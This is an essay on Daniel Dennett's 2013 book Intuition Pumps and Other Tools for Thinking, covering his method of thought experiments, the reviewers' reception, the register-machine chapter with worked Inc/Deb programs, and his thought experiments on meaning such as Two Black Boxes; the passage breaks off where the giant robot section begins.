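# Daniel Dennett's Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking (2013) and its lessons on computation

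## What the book is and what it means by an intuition pump

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett published *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* with W. W. Norton in May 2013. Dennett (1942–2024) wrote mostly about consciousness, evolution and free will. He spent more than forty years at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where he co-directed the Center for Cognitive Studies. The wider public knew him as one of the "Four Horsemen of New Atheism" (Daily Nous, 2024). He refused to treat the mind as a mystery that science couldn't explain. In *Daniel Dennett*, his Tufts colleague Epstein (2025) describes much of his work as a search for the ordinary mechanisms underlying the mind.

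The book has two purposes, which are in tension. Dennett told Tufts Now in *A Thinker's Tool Box* (2013) that philosophers should be more self-conscious about their methods and that he wanted to explain his own, which makes the book sound like a manual. But he also says, in a line quoted in Weiner's *Is the Brain No Different From a Light Switch?* (2013), that he will use his tools to move the reader's mind to "a quite radical vision of meaning, mind, and free will". Most of the reviewers' complaints stem from this second purpose.

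Dennett groups his 77 short chapters into parts but numbers them continuously. Some reviewers call the parts chapters, so their references do not match his numbering. Goldberg (2014), in *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett*, lists the topics in order. Chapters 1 to 12 offer tools for arguing about any subject, including advice on learning from mistakes and a warning about the word "surely", which authors tend to use where they lack proof. Chapters 13 to 33 deal with meaning, with an interlude about computers in which the reader learns to program a very simple imaginary machine. The remaining chapters cover evolution (34 to 52), consciousness (53 to 64), free will (65 to 73) and philosophy itself (74 to 77).

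Sandis (2013), in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett*, found that much of the material was reworked from Dennett's fifteen earlier books, and Eric Banks, in Bookforum's *This Is Your Brain, On*, saw from the notes that some of it goes back to 1969. But Shea (2015), in his review *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, finds a significant amount that is new or revised, and thinks the format often gives an old example a helpful new setting. According to *Book review* (2016), Dennett worked through the draft with undergraduates in a Tufts seminar. He thinks this helps because experts explain too little when they write for each other, and find better ways of making their points when they have to face curious outsiders.

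### A story that produces conviction

A thought experiment is an imagined situation used to test or support a claim. Some are rigorous. In the introduction, Dennett writes that others are little stories designed to provoke "a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition" in favour of the storyteller's thesis. He calls these intuition pumps. The listener comes to feel that the thesis must be true without following a chain of premises to it. In the video *Daniel Dennett: An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he compared them to Aesop's fables, which also come with a moral, and called them "persuasion machines".

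Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticize the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on Dennett's method, reprints the passage. Dennett called the intuition pump "a persuader or pedagogical tool", useful for persuading others of a truth one already has but typically not for discovering one. He accused Searle of relying almost entirely on "ill-gotten gains".

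Dennett's later accounts of that first use do not quite agree. In remarks that Brockman (1996) published as *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, he recalled that it "was derogatory". In the 2013 book he protests that readers were wrong to take the term as disparaging: "On the contrary, I love intuition pumps!" The 1980 text supports both accounts, since Dennett attacked Searle's pump there while saying that he loved to use such things himself. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he was already describing the intuition pump as "a popular strategy in philosophy", in a definition that the encyclopedia entry *Intuition pump* quotes. In 2013 he plainly uses the term neutrally, saying that some pumps are excellent, some dubious, and a few downright deceptive.

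By 2013 he also claimed more for them, saying in the book that a well-made pump can be valuable in two ways. The story blocks a tempting path to error if the intuition turns out to be reliable, and it may draw attention to what is wrong with its own assumptions if the intuition still seems doubtful. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* treats this as a change from his view in 1980, because a device that exposes bad assumptions does more than persuade. That may be right, but Dennett never withdrew the earlier description. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, cite the sentence about persuaders and pedagogical tools from near the end of the 2013 book.

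Sandis objects to the name "intuition pump" because "intuition" suggests that a thought experiment rests on a hunch. He argues that thought experiments often appeal instead to a fundamental commitment or a conceptual truth, or catch somebody in an inconsistency. This is a fair objection to using the label for every thought experiment. It is weaker against the narrower definition, which classifies stories by the kind of conviction they are meant to produce, whether or not that conviction is sound.

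### Why philosophers should need stories

Dennett argues that philosophers, unlike mathematicians, often can't start from axioms, because the problems they inherit have no agreed "fixed points" from which a strict method could begin, and much of the work is finding the right question. He thinks intuition pumps are most useful at that stage, when people are confused about what would count as an answer, because a vivid case gives them something concrete to reason about. In the book's epigraph, Bo Dahlbom says that people can't do much carpentry with their bare hands or much thinking with their bare brains.

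His other reason is historical. He told Brockman that the great works of philosophy are "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". He lists Plato's cave, Descartes's evil demon and Hobbes's state of nature, and says he knows of no philosopher who regards any of them as a logically sound argument. Students remember the cave years after they have forgotten the reasoning around it. Dennett concludes that the stories are the real legacy of philosophy. But memorable stories might also outlive their refutations, which would be a reason to distrust them. Dennett would partly agree, since he sees the history of philosophy as largely a history of very smart people making very tempting mistakes, and thinks we study it to avoid repeating them.

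Many of the book's tools are not intuition pumps. "Beware of the Prime Mammal", for instance, is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that derives a contradiction from its premises. Its premises are that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that there have been only finitely many mammals. If there has ever been a mammal, the first premise implies an endless line of mammal mothers, which contradicts the second. The argument concludes that there are no mammals. Tufts Now explains that the first premise is at fault because it assumes a sharp line between mammals and their reptile ancestors, while the fossils show a gradual transition.

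### Boom crutches and turning the knobs

Dennett calls the bad tools "boom crutches" because, as he puts it, they explode in your face. They "only seem to aid in understanding" and in fact spread confusion. Some are tricks of wording. He is especially hard on "rathering", a kind of what he calls "Goulding", after the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, an old opponent. His invented example is roughly this: people are not mere moist robots; it is *rather* that they have free will and are responsible for their deeds. The word "rather" hides an unargued assumption that one must choose between the two, whereas Dennett holds that people are moist robots and also have free will.

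A defective story is harder to catch than a defective word because it works by feeling right. Dennett recommends a test from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist with whom he edited *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter advised treating an intuition pump as a gadget with many settings and trying to "turn all the knobs", which means varying each detail of the story to see whether it still produces the same intuition. If the intuition survives changes that shouldn't matter, there is some reason to trust it, but if changing a supposedly irrelevant detail makes it disappear, that detail was producing it.

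An invented example, not one of Dennett's, shows how this works. Suppose somebody wants to prove that finders may keep what they find. In their story, a woman walking alone down an empty street sees a five-pound note in the gutter and pockets it. Most people will agree that she has done nothing wrong. We can then turn the knobs by changing details of the story. If the note becomes coins, or the street becomes a beach, people will still agree. If she finds an envelope with five thousand pounds inside, they will start to doubt it. If she sees the five-pound note fall from the coat of a man ten steps ahead of her, they will no longer agree. She finds the money in every version, so the judgment in the first story depended on the small sum and the untraceable owner, not on the finding.

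This shows only that the story cannot support the general rule, not that she should have handed the note in. Dennett puts the same limit on his own results. After varying a thought experiment about free will, he says he has shown only that this particular pump is "not at all to be trusted", not that people can be responsible in a determined world. The test also needs somebody to judge which details *ought* to make no difference. Someone who defends finders-keepers could answer that a note still fluttering behind its owner is not yet lost, so the last variation does not test the rule. Hofstadter and Dennett conceded in 1981 that these are "matters of delicate judgment", and the 2013 book has no rule for settling them.

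The book's rule of thumb is that the further a story departs from reality, the less useful it is. For example, suppose a demon could turn water solid at room temperature by smiling at it. Dennett thinks the question of whether the result would be ice is too silly to deserve an answer. He knows many philosophers would object that bare logical possibility is exactly what they want to examine, but he doesn't think such possibility matters much.

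### Failures of imagination

That impatience comes from Dennett's broader charge that philosophers mistake a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. When they cannot picture how a claim could be true, they conclude that it is impossible. Descartes had treated conceiving as separate from imagining, so that one could conceive of a thing without picturing it in any detail. Dennett disagrees. He argues that conceiving of something requires imagining it properly, which "is hard work", and that what nobody can conceive of today may become obvious once people have done more of that work. In a passage quoted in LibraryThing's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he says that when someone calls evolution without a designer inconceivable, he is tempted to reply, "You left your thinking tools behind and you're hardly trying."

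Dennett accuses Leibniz, among others, of a failure of imagination. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that looked like a perception. Dennett compares him to the geneticist William Bateson, who could not imagine how a merely material thing could have all the powers of a gene. The best objection to this comparison is in Slagle's (2014) review, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. Slagle replies that Bateson did not see how matter could do what genes do, whereas Leibniz claimed to see that a mechanism could *not* produce perception, much as Hume saw that no number of facts adds up to an "ought". In his view, making the machine more complicated does not help, any more than walking further gets you to the Moon. Slagle allows that Leibniz may be wrong, but says Dennett has to argue for that.

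Slagle is right that diagnosing a failure of imagination does not refute Leibniz's argument. But it is hard to tell whether you have seen that something is impossible or have only failed to imagine it well enough, because you may feel equally certain in both cases. Leibniz therefore can't rest his case on what he sees in the mill. To show that mills can think, Dennett needs a positive account of how mechanical parts could add up to a mind, and Slagle grants that Dennett's work as a whole is one long attempt to give one.

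### What reviewers made of it

Early reviews in the general press were mostly favorable. Jennifer Schuessler of the New York Times described the book as "largely adapted from previous writings" but also "a lively primer" on Dennett's answers to the big questions (quoted in *Dennett and Intuition Pumps*, 2013). Penguin, the British publisher, displays one-line praise from Nature and the Guardian, though publishers choose such lines. Publishers Weekly's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) praised the opening lessons in argument but called the rest "scattershot".

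Among philosophers, Shea calls the book an excellent introduction to Dennett and the debates he took part in, and Slagle calls it an excellent survey. Goldberg, who took two courses with Dennett in the 1990s and finds much of his work persuasive, wonders who needs the book. He says readers who know the earlier books will learn little from it, and readers who want the full arguments should read those books instead. He thinks Dennett included too much cleverness at the expense of thoroughness.

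Sandis's complaint is more damaging, because it concerns the title. He says the first dozen chapters present neutral tools and the rest argue for Dennett's own views. In Bookforum, Banks similarly asks what separates a good pump from a flawed one if the only successful ones support Dennett's theories. Dennett considers the Chinese Room defective, but it had provoked at least a hundred papers by the mid-1990s, and Banks thinks that makes it a fertile tool for thinking. These objections can be partly answered. A story can provoke a hundred papers because it is confusing, and turning the knobs is a neutral test that any reader can apply to Dennett's own stories. Even Sandis counts it among the book's successes. But Dennett mostly applies the test to his opponents' stories, and a manual would have given equal time to taking his own apart.

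Dennett prefers a short, vivid case to a long, careful argument, and advises philosophers to make sure they can explain the importance of their work to people outside the field. Shea worries that this, taken strictly, counts against anyone whose position is complicated and counterintuitive, however good their reasons. In a review quoted in *If it's not worth doing…* (2013), the philosopher David Papineau reported that some of Dennett's peers felt he had "sacrificed precision for the common touch". Papineau added that Dennett's defence was impatience with clever scholasticism, on the grounds that if a thing is not worth doing, it is not worth doing well.

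Since Dennett's death, the book has been admired for its method as much as its doctrines. *Daniel Dennett has died*, a tribute on the web forum LessWrong, calls it "full of helpful cognitive strategies". Williams and Barwich go furthest, because they think Dennett undersold intuition pumps by calling them persuaders. They read him as treating intuitions as practised but fallible judgments about how to apply a word. In their view, a pump built from good science can retrain those judgments, and this contributes to discovery. One of their examples is the interlude on computers, where Dennett stops arguing and asks the reader to write programs for a few hours. A critic such as Thomas Nagel, who holds that Dennett discards obvious facts about experience to save a thesis, will reply that retraining intuitions this way assumes science has the authority to correct them. Williams and Barwich accept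 that assumption as part of Dennett's naturalism.

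## The register machine and the seven secrets of computer power

The programs are in chapter 24, "The Seven Secrets of Computer Power Revealed", which is 25 pages long, while most chapters in the book are only a few. Danny Reviews (2015) raises the question of whether a formal model of computation is any more a "tool for thinking" than set theory or special relativity.

Dennett had been teaching the material for decades. It comes from an introductory computing course that he and the philosopher George Smith taught at Tufts in the 1980s. RodRego is a program that simulates the very simple computer in the chapter. According to Dennett's project page, *RodRego*, it started in 1986 with a version for DOS, and it now runs in a web browser.

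Dennett insists that readers do the exercises because he wants to dispel the suspicion that something hidden explains the seemingly magical things computers do. Readers who carry out every step by hand know that nothing else was involved, whereas just being told that it all comes down to simple steps doesn't dispel the suspicion.

A register machine is an idealised computer made of numbered stores, called registers, and a processor that follows a numbered list of instructions. Each register holds a whole number of any size. It helps to picture the registers as bins of balls, as Stoytchev draws them in *Register Machines*, the slides for an engineering course at Iowa State University.

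Several people developed the register machine. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, and in the 1950s logicians looked for a model closer to a real computer. Hao Wang presented one in 1954, though it still used a tape. By 1961 Marvin Minsky and Joachim Lambek had described machines that only add one, subtract one and jump to another instruction if a register is empty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Counter machine*.

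### Three instructions

Dennett's machine has three instructions. Inc adds one to a register and then goes to a given line of the program. Deb, short for "decrement or branch", subtracts one from a register and goes to a given line, but if the register is already empty it branches to a different line instead. End stops the machine. This program adds the number in register 1 to the number in register 2:

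```
1  Deb 1 2 3
2  Inc 2 1
3  End
```

Line 1 means: take one from register 1 and go to line 2, or, if register 1 is empty, go to line 3. Line 2 means: add one to register 2 and go back to line 1. With 2 in register 1 and 5 in register 2, the machine does this:

| Step | What happens | Register 1 | Register 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | Deb takes one from register 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Inc adds one to register 2 | 1 | 6 |
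| 3 | Deb takes one from register 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | Inc adds one to register 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | Deb finds register 1 empty and branches to line 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | End | 0 | 7 |

If we swap the numbers, so that register 1 starts with 5 and register 2 with 2, the answer is still 7 but the machine takes 12 steps. Each ball in register 1 takes two steps, one Deb and one Inc. Finishing takes two more, a Deb when the register is empty and the End. So if register 1 starts with the number n, the program takes 2n + 2 steps, whatever is in register 2.

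Stoytchev asks his students where the deleted balls go and where the new ones come from. The machine removes a ball from one register and makes a new one in another, so no ball moves between them. The result is a sum only because the program pairs the two operations.

Adding in this way wipes out the number in register 1, which is awkward if you need it again. Copying a number without losing it takes more work. Stoytchev's slides include a copying program that starts by emptying the other two registers it uses. This shorter version assumes that registers 2 and 3 are empty already, and copies register 1 into register 3:

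```
1  Deb 1 2 4
2  Inc 3 3
3  Inc 2 1
4  Deb 2 5 6
5  Inc 1 4
6  End
```

Lines 1 to 3 count register 1 down to zero, adding a ball to both register 2 and register 3 each time. Lines 4 and 5 count register 2 down and refill register 1. The program needs the spare copy in register 2 because the machine can measure a number only by counting it down, which destroys it. With only one copy, refilling register 1 would use that copy up. Copying a number n takes 5n + 3 steps, so copying 2 takes 13.

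All of this depends on the branch in Deb. If Deb always went to the same line, whether or not the register was empty, the machine would follow the same path through the program whatever numbers it started with. A program of ten lines would either stop within ten steps or loop forever, and no such program could add numbers of every size. With the branch, the next step depends on what is in a register, and three lines can add any two numbers. Stoytchev labels this instruction "our if statement".

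### Competence without comprehension

Dennett draws seven "secrets" from the machine. The first is that it does perfect arithmetic without understanding what it is doing, which he calls competence without comprehension. When "computer" was a job title, the people who did the calculating needed some grasp of arithmetic. Turing saw, as Dennett puts it in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, that you could "squeeze out the last tiny smidgens of understanding" and leave only mechanical actions. Dennett thinks Darwin had made the same discovery about living things, since natural selection produces good designs without understanding them. Both men overturned the assumption that comprehension is the source of competence. Dennett notes that we run our schools on that assumption.

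A mistake in some lecture notes shows the point better than a correct program does. *Automata and Computers*, from a course for cognitive science students, has a 13-line program meant to add registers 1 and 2 and put the total in register 3, leaving the originals intact. One Inc instruction goes to line 11 when it should go back to line 8. With 3 in register 1 and 4 in register 2, the program therefore counts only one of the four balls and gives the answer 4, not 7. The machine runs the faulty program exactly as well as it would run the corrected one. It is a mistake only because of what the programmer wanted, and nothing in the registers represents that. (Whether enough competence of this kind could add up to comprehension is a question for Dennett's thought experiments about meaning.)

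The second secret is that what a number in a register stands for depends on the program. A 7 might be seven apples, the letter G or a Sunday. The third follows from it. Since a number can stand for anything, a register machine can in principle "notice" any pattern or feature that somebody can express in numbers. Here is an invented example, a program that puts a 1 in register 3 (empty at the start) if registers 1 and 2 hold the same number:

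```
1  Deb 1 2 3
2  Deb 2 1 5
3  Deb 2 5 4
4  Inc 3 5
5  End
```

The program takes balls from the two registers in turn and reaches line 4 only if both run out together. If the numbers encode neighbouring letters in a text, it detects double letters. If they are brightness readings from neighbouring points in a photograph, it detects places without an edge. Dennett puts "notice" in quotation marks, which is right at this stage because the program only tests whether two numbers are equal.

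### Programs as numbers

The fourth secret is that if a number can stand for anything, it can also stand for an instruction or the address of a register. The fifth is that every possible program can have its own number, which a universal machine can treat as a list of instructions and carry out.

The coding below is a standard textbook method, not Dennett's own. It relies on the fact that every whole number above 1 breaks down into prime numbers in exactly one way. Let Inc be 1, Deb be 2 and End be 3. To code an instruction, take the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 in order and raise each to the power of the next item in the instruction:

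- "Deb 1 2 3" becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5² × 7³ = 102,900.
- "Inc 2 1" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.
- "End" becomes 2³ = 8.

Anyone given the number 90 can recover the instruction by dividing. It has one factor of 2, so the instruction is Inc; two factors of 3, so the register is number 2; and one factor of 5, so the next line is line 1. The same method combines the three lines into one number, 2¹⁰²⁹⁰⁰ × 3⁹⁰ × 5⁸. This is very wasteful, since the number has more than 31,000 digits, but a register can hold it because it is a whole number.

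A second register machine can hold that huge number in one of its registers. Another register keeps track of which line comes next. A third holds the contents of the imitated machine's registers in the same code, so 2 and 5 become 2² × 3⁵ = 972. The program on this second machine never changes. It divides the huge number by 2 as often as it can, counts 102,900 divisions, and factors 102,900 the same way to get "Deb 1 2 3". To take one from the imitated register 1, it divides 972 by 2, which leaves 486. The next line decodes as "Inc 2 1", so it multiplies by 3 and gets 1,458. Another round gives 729 and then 2,187, which is 3⁷. No 2s are left, so the imitated register 1 is empty and register 2 holds 7. Multiplying and dividing are repeated adding and subtracting, so Inc and Deb can perform all these steps with a few spare registers.

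A machine like this is universal because it will run any program if you give it the right number. Hall's *Unlimited Register Machines, Gödelization and Universality*, a talk for programmers, starts from Dennett's chapter and ends by building one. Real computers also keep their programs in memory alongside their data, but, as LMU's *Register Machines* points out, they don't have the theoretical model's unlimited storage.

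The imitated machine in the example is a virtual machine. It has no bins or balls of its own and exists only as a pattern in what the other machine is doing. Students on the course that uses *Automata and Computers* build one in its main exercise, which is to write a Python program that behaves like a ten-register RodRego. Java programs also run on a virtual machine, so the same program can run on many kinds of computer. Dennett credits Java more than any other invention with the Internet's versatility, the one claim in the book that Danny Reviews found "very wrong".

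Virtual machines matter to Dennett because he thinks consciousness is something like one. He told Brockman that the comparison is a good intuition pump but takes a while to set up, because most people don't know computing jargon. He uses Chapter 24 and the two chapters after it, on algorithms and virtual machines, to set it up.

### Are later computers only faster?

The sixth secret is that all the improvements in computers since Turing's paper-tape machine are just ways of making them faster. This holds up very well as a claim about what computers can compute. Logicians have proposed many exact definitions of calculating by rule, and *Automata and Computers* quotes the philosopher B. Jack Copeland's summary that they all cover the same functions, the ones a Turing machine can compute. LMU's notes add that two instructions are enough to compute these functions, one that adds one and one that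 either subtracts one or jumps. Dennett calls these instructions Inc and Deb. Strictly speaking, a modern laptop can compute less than Dennett's machine, because the laptop's memory is limited.

The word "simply" is harder to defend. If register 1 holds 10²⁰, the adding program needs about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, which would take more than six thousand years at a billion steps a second. A child who knows column addition can add the same number in about twenty steps, one for each digit. Both methods compute the same function, but the program is too slow to be useful for numbers this large.

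The child's advantage comes from writing the number as digits instead of as a heap of balls, not from having quick hands. Dennett's machine could do the same if somebody gave each digit its own register and wrote a longer program, and it would then finish in roughly a thousand steps. According to Surf Wiki, register machines of every kind can compute the same things, but their speed depends heavily on the details of the design. So "faster" covers better ways of representing a problem as well as better hardware, and together these determine what anybody can compute in practice. Dennett can't treat speed as trivial, because in his dispute with John Searle he argues that intelligence requires it.

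The seventh secret is that there are no more secrets. Dennett is joking, but he also means that a reader who has followed the first six has not missed a deeper principle that only engineers know.

Teachers have used the chapter in their courses. Stoytchev assigned it in his digital logic class at Iowa State in fall 2025 and included register machines among the final exam topics. An undated set of his slides shows that he had also assigned it earlier, when the course had a different number. In Psybertron's *Hold Your Definition*, a blogger says the chapter should be compulsory in the first years of secondary school, and remembers a maths teacher doing much the same exercise with pupils and boxes of beans around 1971. The course behind *Automata and Computers* comes closest to Dennett's purpose, since it begins with the question of whether the mind could be a machine.

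### What Dennett wants philosophers to learn

Philosophers have often argued that a mere mechanism could never do certain things, and Dennett wants them to see that a working program can disprove such claims. If you get a program to model some phenomenon, he writes, there are "no causes at work in the model" beyond those made up of its arithmetical operations. Suppose somebody says that recognising a tune takes a special power that no mechanism has. If a program then recognises tunes, the claim is false, and nobody has to search the program for the special power, because its programmers know everything that went into it.

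Dennett can use this to respond to Leibniz's mill, where the visitor saw parts pushing one another but no perception. A person who works through the copy program by hand sees balls appear and disappear, one at a time. No single step looks like copying, but the result is a copy. The comparison is limited because anyone can check whether register 3 holds the right number, while perception is much harder to check from outside. Still, it shows that you can't find out what a mechanism does by looking at its parts one by one.

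The lesson also applies only once somebody has a working program, and it doesn't establish whether a program is the best way to explain the phenomenon. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has warned that the computer model can narrow the imagination as well as widen it. He draws on another philosopher Tim van Gelder's example of the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed.

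Someone fresh from Dennett's exercises would probably try to solve Watt's problem with a program that measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, the program works out how far to move the steam valve and moves it. Either way, it then goes back to the start. Watt's device instead uses a spindle that turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The arms and the engine affect each other all the time, so the device has no separate steps for measuring and calculating. Van Gelder argued that thinking may be more like this than like running a program.

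Dennett had answered van Gelder long before the book came out, in *Revolution, no! Reform, si!* (1998). He accepted that cognitive science should take such systems more seriously but denied that this was revolutionary. He pointed out that a trained acrobat and a drunk lurching down the road are both systems of interacting forces, and that explaining why one does well and the other doesn't requires talking about information and about getting things right or wrong. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to do without representations altogether, but it does little to address Zawidzki's worry about what people find easy to picture after a few hours of Inc and Deb. Dennett should take the risk of causing a failure of imagination seriously, since he accuses other philosophers of such failures.

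Dennett warns against taking the comparison between brains and computers too literally. In *THE NORMAL WELL-TEMPERED MIND*, he says the brain is a computer, but "so different from any computer that you're used to". Conscious Entities' *Dennett recants* (2017) quotes him going further, saying the brain is "certainly not a digital computer running binary code". The same post objects that he still describes the brain as a parallel system simulating a serial machine, which it calls absurd.

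The governor does not support the view that minds need a mysterious extra ingredient, since it is as mechanical as a register machine and has no more understanding. Nor does it refute the sixth secret, because a register machine could simulate it to any desired accuracy. But the simulation would work by repeatedly calculating the angle of the arms, and the real governor does not work that way.

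## Dennett's thought experiments on meaning and consciousness

Most people think they understand arithmetic, but nobody thinks a register machine does. Dennett has to explain how a person's understanding could arise from such machinery without adding anything mysterious. He uses a word for the cases in between and a method for breaking a mind down into parts.

Dennett uses the word "sorta" to describe how computers understand. A processor doesn't really understand the command to add two numbers, he writes, but it reliably adds them and puts the sum in the right place, so it sorta understands. A few levels up, the operating system sorta understands that it is checking for transmission errors, and higher still a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. This "sorta operator" lets engineers treat each level as a building block. They need to know what the level below does,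 but not how it works, as long as it works well enough.

Dennett applies the word "sorta" to people too. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and he says he sorta understands E = mc². He sees no point at which real understanding begins, just as there was no first mammal.

*The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes a passage from the 1970s, decades before *Intuition Pumps*, in which Dennett describes how a programmer might get a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the job among imaginary agents, or homunculi ("little men"), who evaluate, remember and oversee. Each agent is then replaced by a team of less clever agents, until the remaining agents only have to pick the larger of two numbers and a machine can replace them. A register machine could do that job by taking balls from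 two registers in turn and checking which runs out first. A single homunculus would explain nothing, because it would need a mind of its own. Dividing the work among ever simpler agents avoids this problem because the division ends in tasks a machine can do.

In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett changed his mind about where the cascade ends. He had pictured neurons as obedient clerks, but now thought they play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles" and that the truly mindless parts are the proteins and other machinery inside them. Gessell and De Brigard argue that the agents we reach by dividing up a person may therefore not match the ones we reach by building up from neurons. This is a serious problem for neuroscientists who want to know which part of the brain does which job. It is less of a problem for Dennett's main argument, because the cascade still ends,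 but at a lower level.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor denies that the parts of a mind have to be stupider than the whole. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor points out that a planet and the nuclei of its atoms both rotate, and nobody thinks this makes physics circular. Scientists have applied the same mathematical model of learning to whole animals and to groups of neurons. If equations define predicting, a neuron can predict in the full sense and we don't need "sorta". This would give Dennett another way to show that a mind can be mechanical. But there is no accepted equation for understanding a sentence, so for now we still need his cascade of simpler parts to explain it.

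### Why comprehension would arise

Slagle objects that if competence comes first, and natural selection favors only competence, a creature that already does everything it needs to do has no use for comprehension. If comprehension arose anyway, selection would not have weeded out unreliable forms of it, so we would have no reason to trust it. Dennett can hardly reply that nobody comprehends anything, because then he wouldn't understand his own theory.

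Dennett thinks that comprehension consists of competences, whereas the objection assumes that it is something beyond them. Suppose two pupils can both add in columns (the example isn't Dennett's). One of them also notices that 47 + 38 can't be 715, can explain why she carries the one, and can work out how to add hours and minutes. We would say that she understands addition better than the other pupil, and the only difference between them is that she can do more. These extra abilities are useful, so selection can favour them. It can also favour better versions of them, since a check that catches errors is more useful than one that misses them.

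Dennett distinguishes creatures that learn by trial and error from creatures that first test actions in an internal model of the world. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, found no explanation of how the second kind evolved from the first. She also asks what chooses among the imagined actions if nobody inside the creature is judging them.

In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) admitted that he had "skimped" on this and offered a sketch. A rat can learn from a single bad experience to avoid food with a certain smell. Dennett suggests that the first creatures to plan ahead ranked their options by a similar gut reaction, so that some actions "smelled" wrong before the creature tried them. Such a reaction can select an action without an inner judge.

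Dennett uses language to explain human comprehension. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* summarises the 2017 book as saying that words gave people new competences for reflecting on and monitoring themselves, which turned them into designers who understand what they are doing. Dennett told Clatterbuck that shared comprehension results from using language and wasn't needed to start using it. Grabarczyk's (2019) *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?* argues that this account has two fatal flaws. One is that Dennett claims to talk only about words, gestures and signs but relies on something more without acknowledging it. Dennett's (2020) *Comment* on the paper described his own treatment of meaning in the book as "rather perfunctory".

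So Dennett can explain why comprehension would be useful, but can only outline how it came about. His answer about trust is also limited, because natural selection favoured good checks on whether berries are poisonous, but not correct views about the philosophy of mind. On those questions we have to rely on experiments and other people's criticism. Slagle could also deny that any number of abilities, however useful, adds up to understanding, which returns the argument to Leibniz's mill.

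### Two Black Boxes

On Slagle's reading, Leibniz saw that no mill could perceive anything, however complicated. To answer that, Dennett needs a mechanism whose every part people can inspect and still miss the meaning in it. He describes one in *Two Black Boxes* (1992), a fable that began as an impromptu reply to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim and reappears in the 2013 book.

Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*. A copper wire connects it to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. When the scientists in the story press *a*, the red light always flashes, and when they press *b*, the green light always flashes. The amber light never flashes. The scientists expect to find one kind of pulse in the wire for *a* and another for *b*, but each press sends a different string of 10,000 ons and offs.

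The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer. They can follow any string through billions of operations until a light comes on, and they understand every step. The amber light comes on for nearly all random strings, and nearly always when they change one bit of a string. Box A contains another ordinary computer, with a different program. The scientists can explain every flash, but they can't find what all the red strings have in common. The only way to tell which light a new string will turn on is to run it through box B or imitate the box step by step.

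Then the two programmers who built the boxes, Al and Bo, turn up. Each had spent years filling a computer with facts about the world and a program for deducing more. Pressing button *a* makes Al's machine pick something it "believes", put it into English and send it in the usual computer code for letters. Button *b* makes it send something it "believes" to be false. Bo's machine checks the sentence against its own facts and flashes red for true or green for false. It flashes amber if the string isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can make a red string by coding "Whales don't fly" or a green one by coding "New York is the capital of Spain".

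Dennett accepts that some enormous physical description of the red strings must exist, because the boxes are only machines, but nobody could use it. Nobody could list the red strings either, since there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible strings of that length. Only a description that uses words like "true" and "believes" is short enough to use and good enough for making new examples. He thinks the same is true of the sounds that English speakers hear as an "r", which have no simple physical feature in common.

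The philosophers in the story send box B a sentence meaning roughly that the box has received this same sentence fewer than 101 times. The light is red the first hundred times and green from then on, although the string of ons and offs is the same each time. So the colour can't depend only on a pattern in the string.

This is a good reply to Leibniz's visitor. The scientists examine every part of the boxes, see only parts affecting one another, and miss the fact that explains the lights. So failing to see meaning in the parts does not prove that the whole has none.

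Zawidzki objects that Dennett's reasoning would also make phlogiston a real cause. Phlogiston, which doesn't exist, was the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Suppose Al and Bo had filled their machines with phlogiston chemistry, so that box A sends the names of materials and box B flashes red for those rich in phlogiston and green for the rest. The scientists would again find no physical pattern, and "rich in phlogiston" would again be the only short description that works, so by Dennett's reasoning phlogiston turns on the red light.

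Some of the "facts" in the fable's machines turn out to be wrong, so one suggestion in the story is that red strings express what box B "believes", whether or not it is true. This also solves the problem of the phlogiston boxes. The red light comes on for charcoal because both machines represent charcoal as rich in phlogiston, which they can do even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

The argument then supports the view that beliefs are real, but not that truth is a cause. Beliefs are what Dennett mainly cares about, but the argument won't yet persuade a philosopher who thinks they are as fictional as phlogiston. Dennett has to answer that phlogiston theory failed outside the boxes, for instance when chemists found that metals gain weight as they burn, whereas we successfully predict people, animals and chess programs by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

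### The giant robot

An obvious objection is that the boxes' strings are about whales only because Al and Bo gave them that meaning. Dennett says in Philosophy Now's *Minds and Machines* that intentionality "is just aboutness". A map of Dublin is about its streets, but many people think the map derives its aboutness from the people who make and read maps, while their own thoughts have original aboutness.

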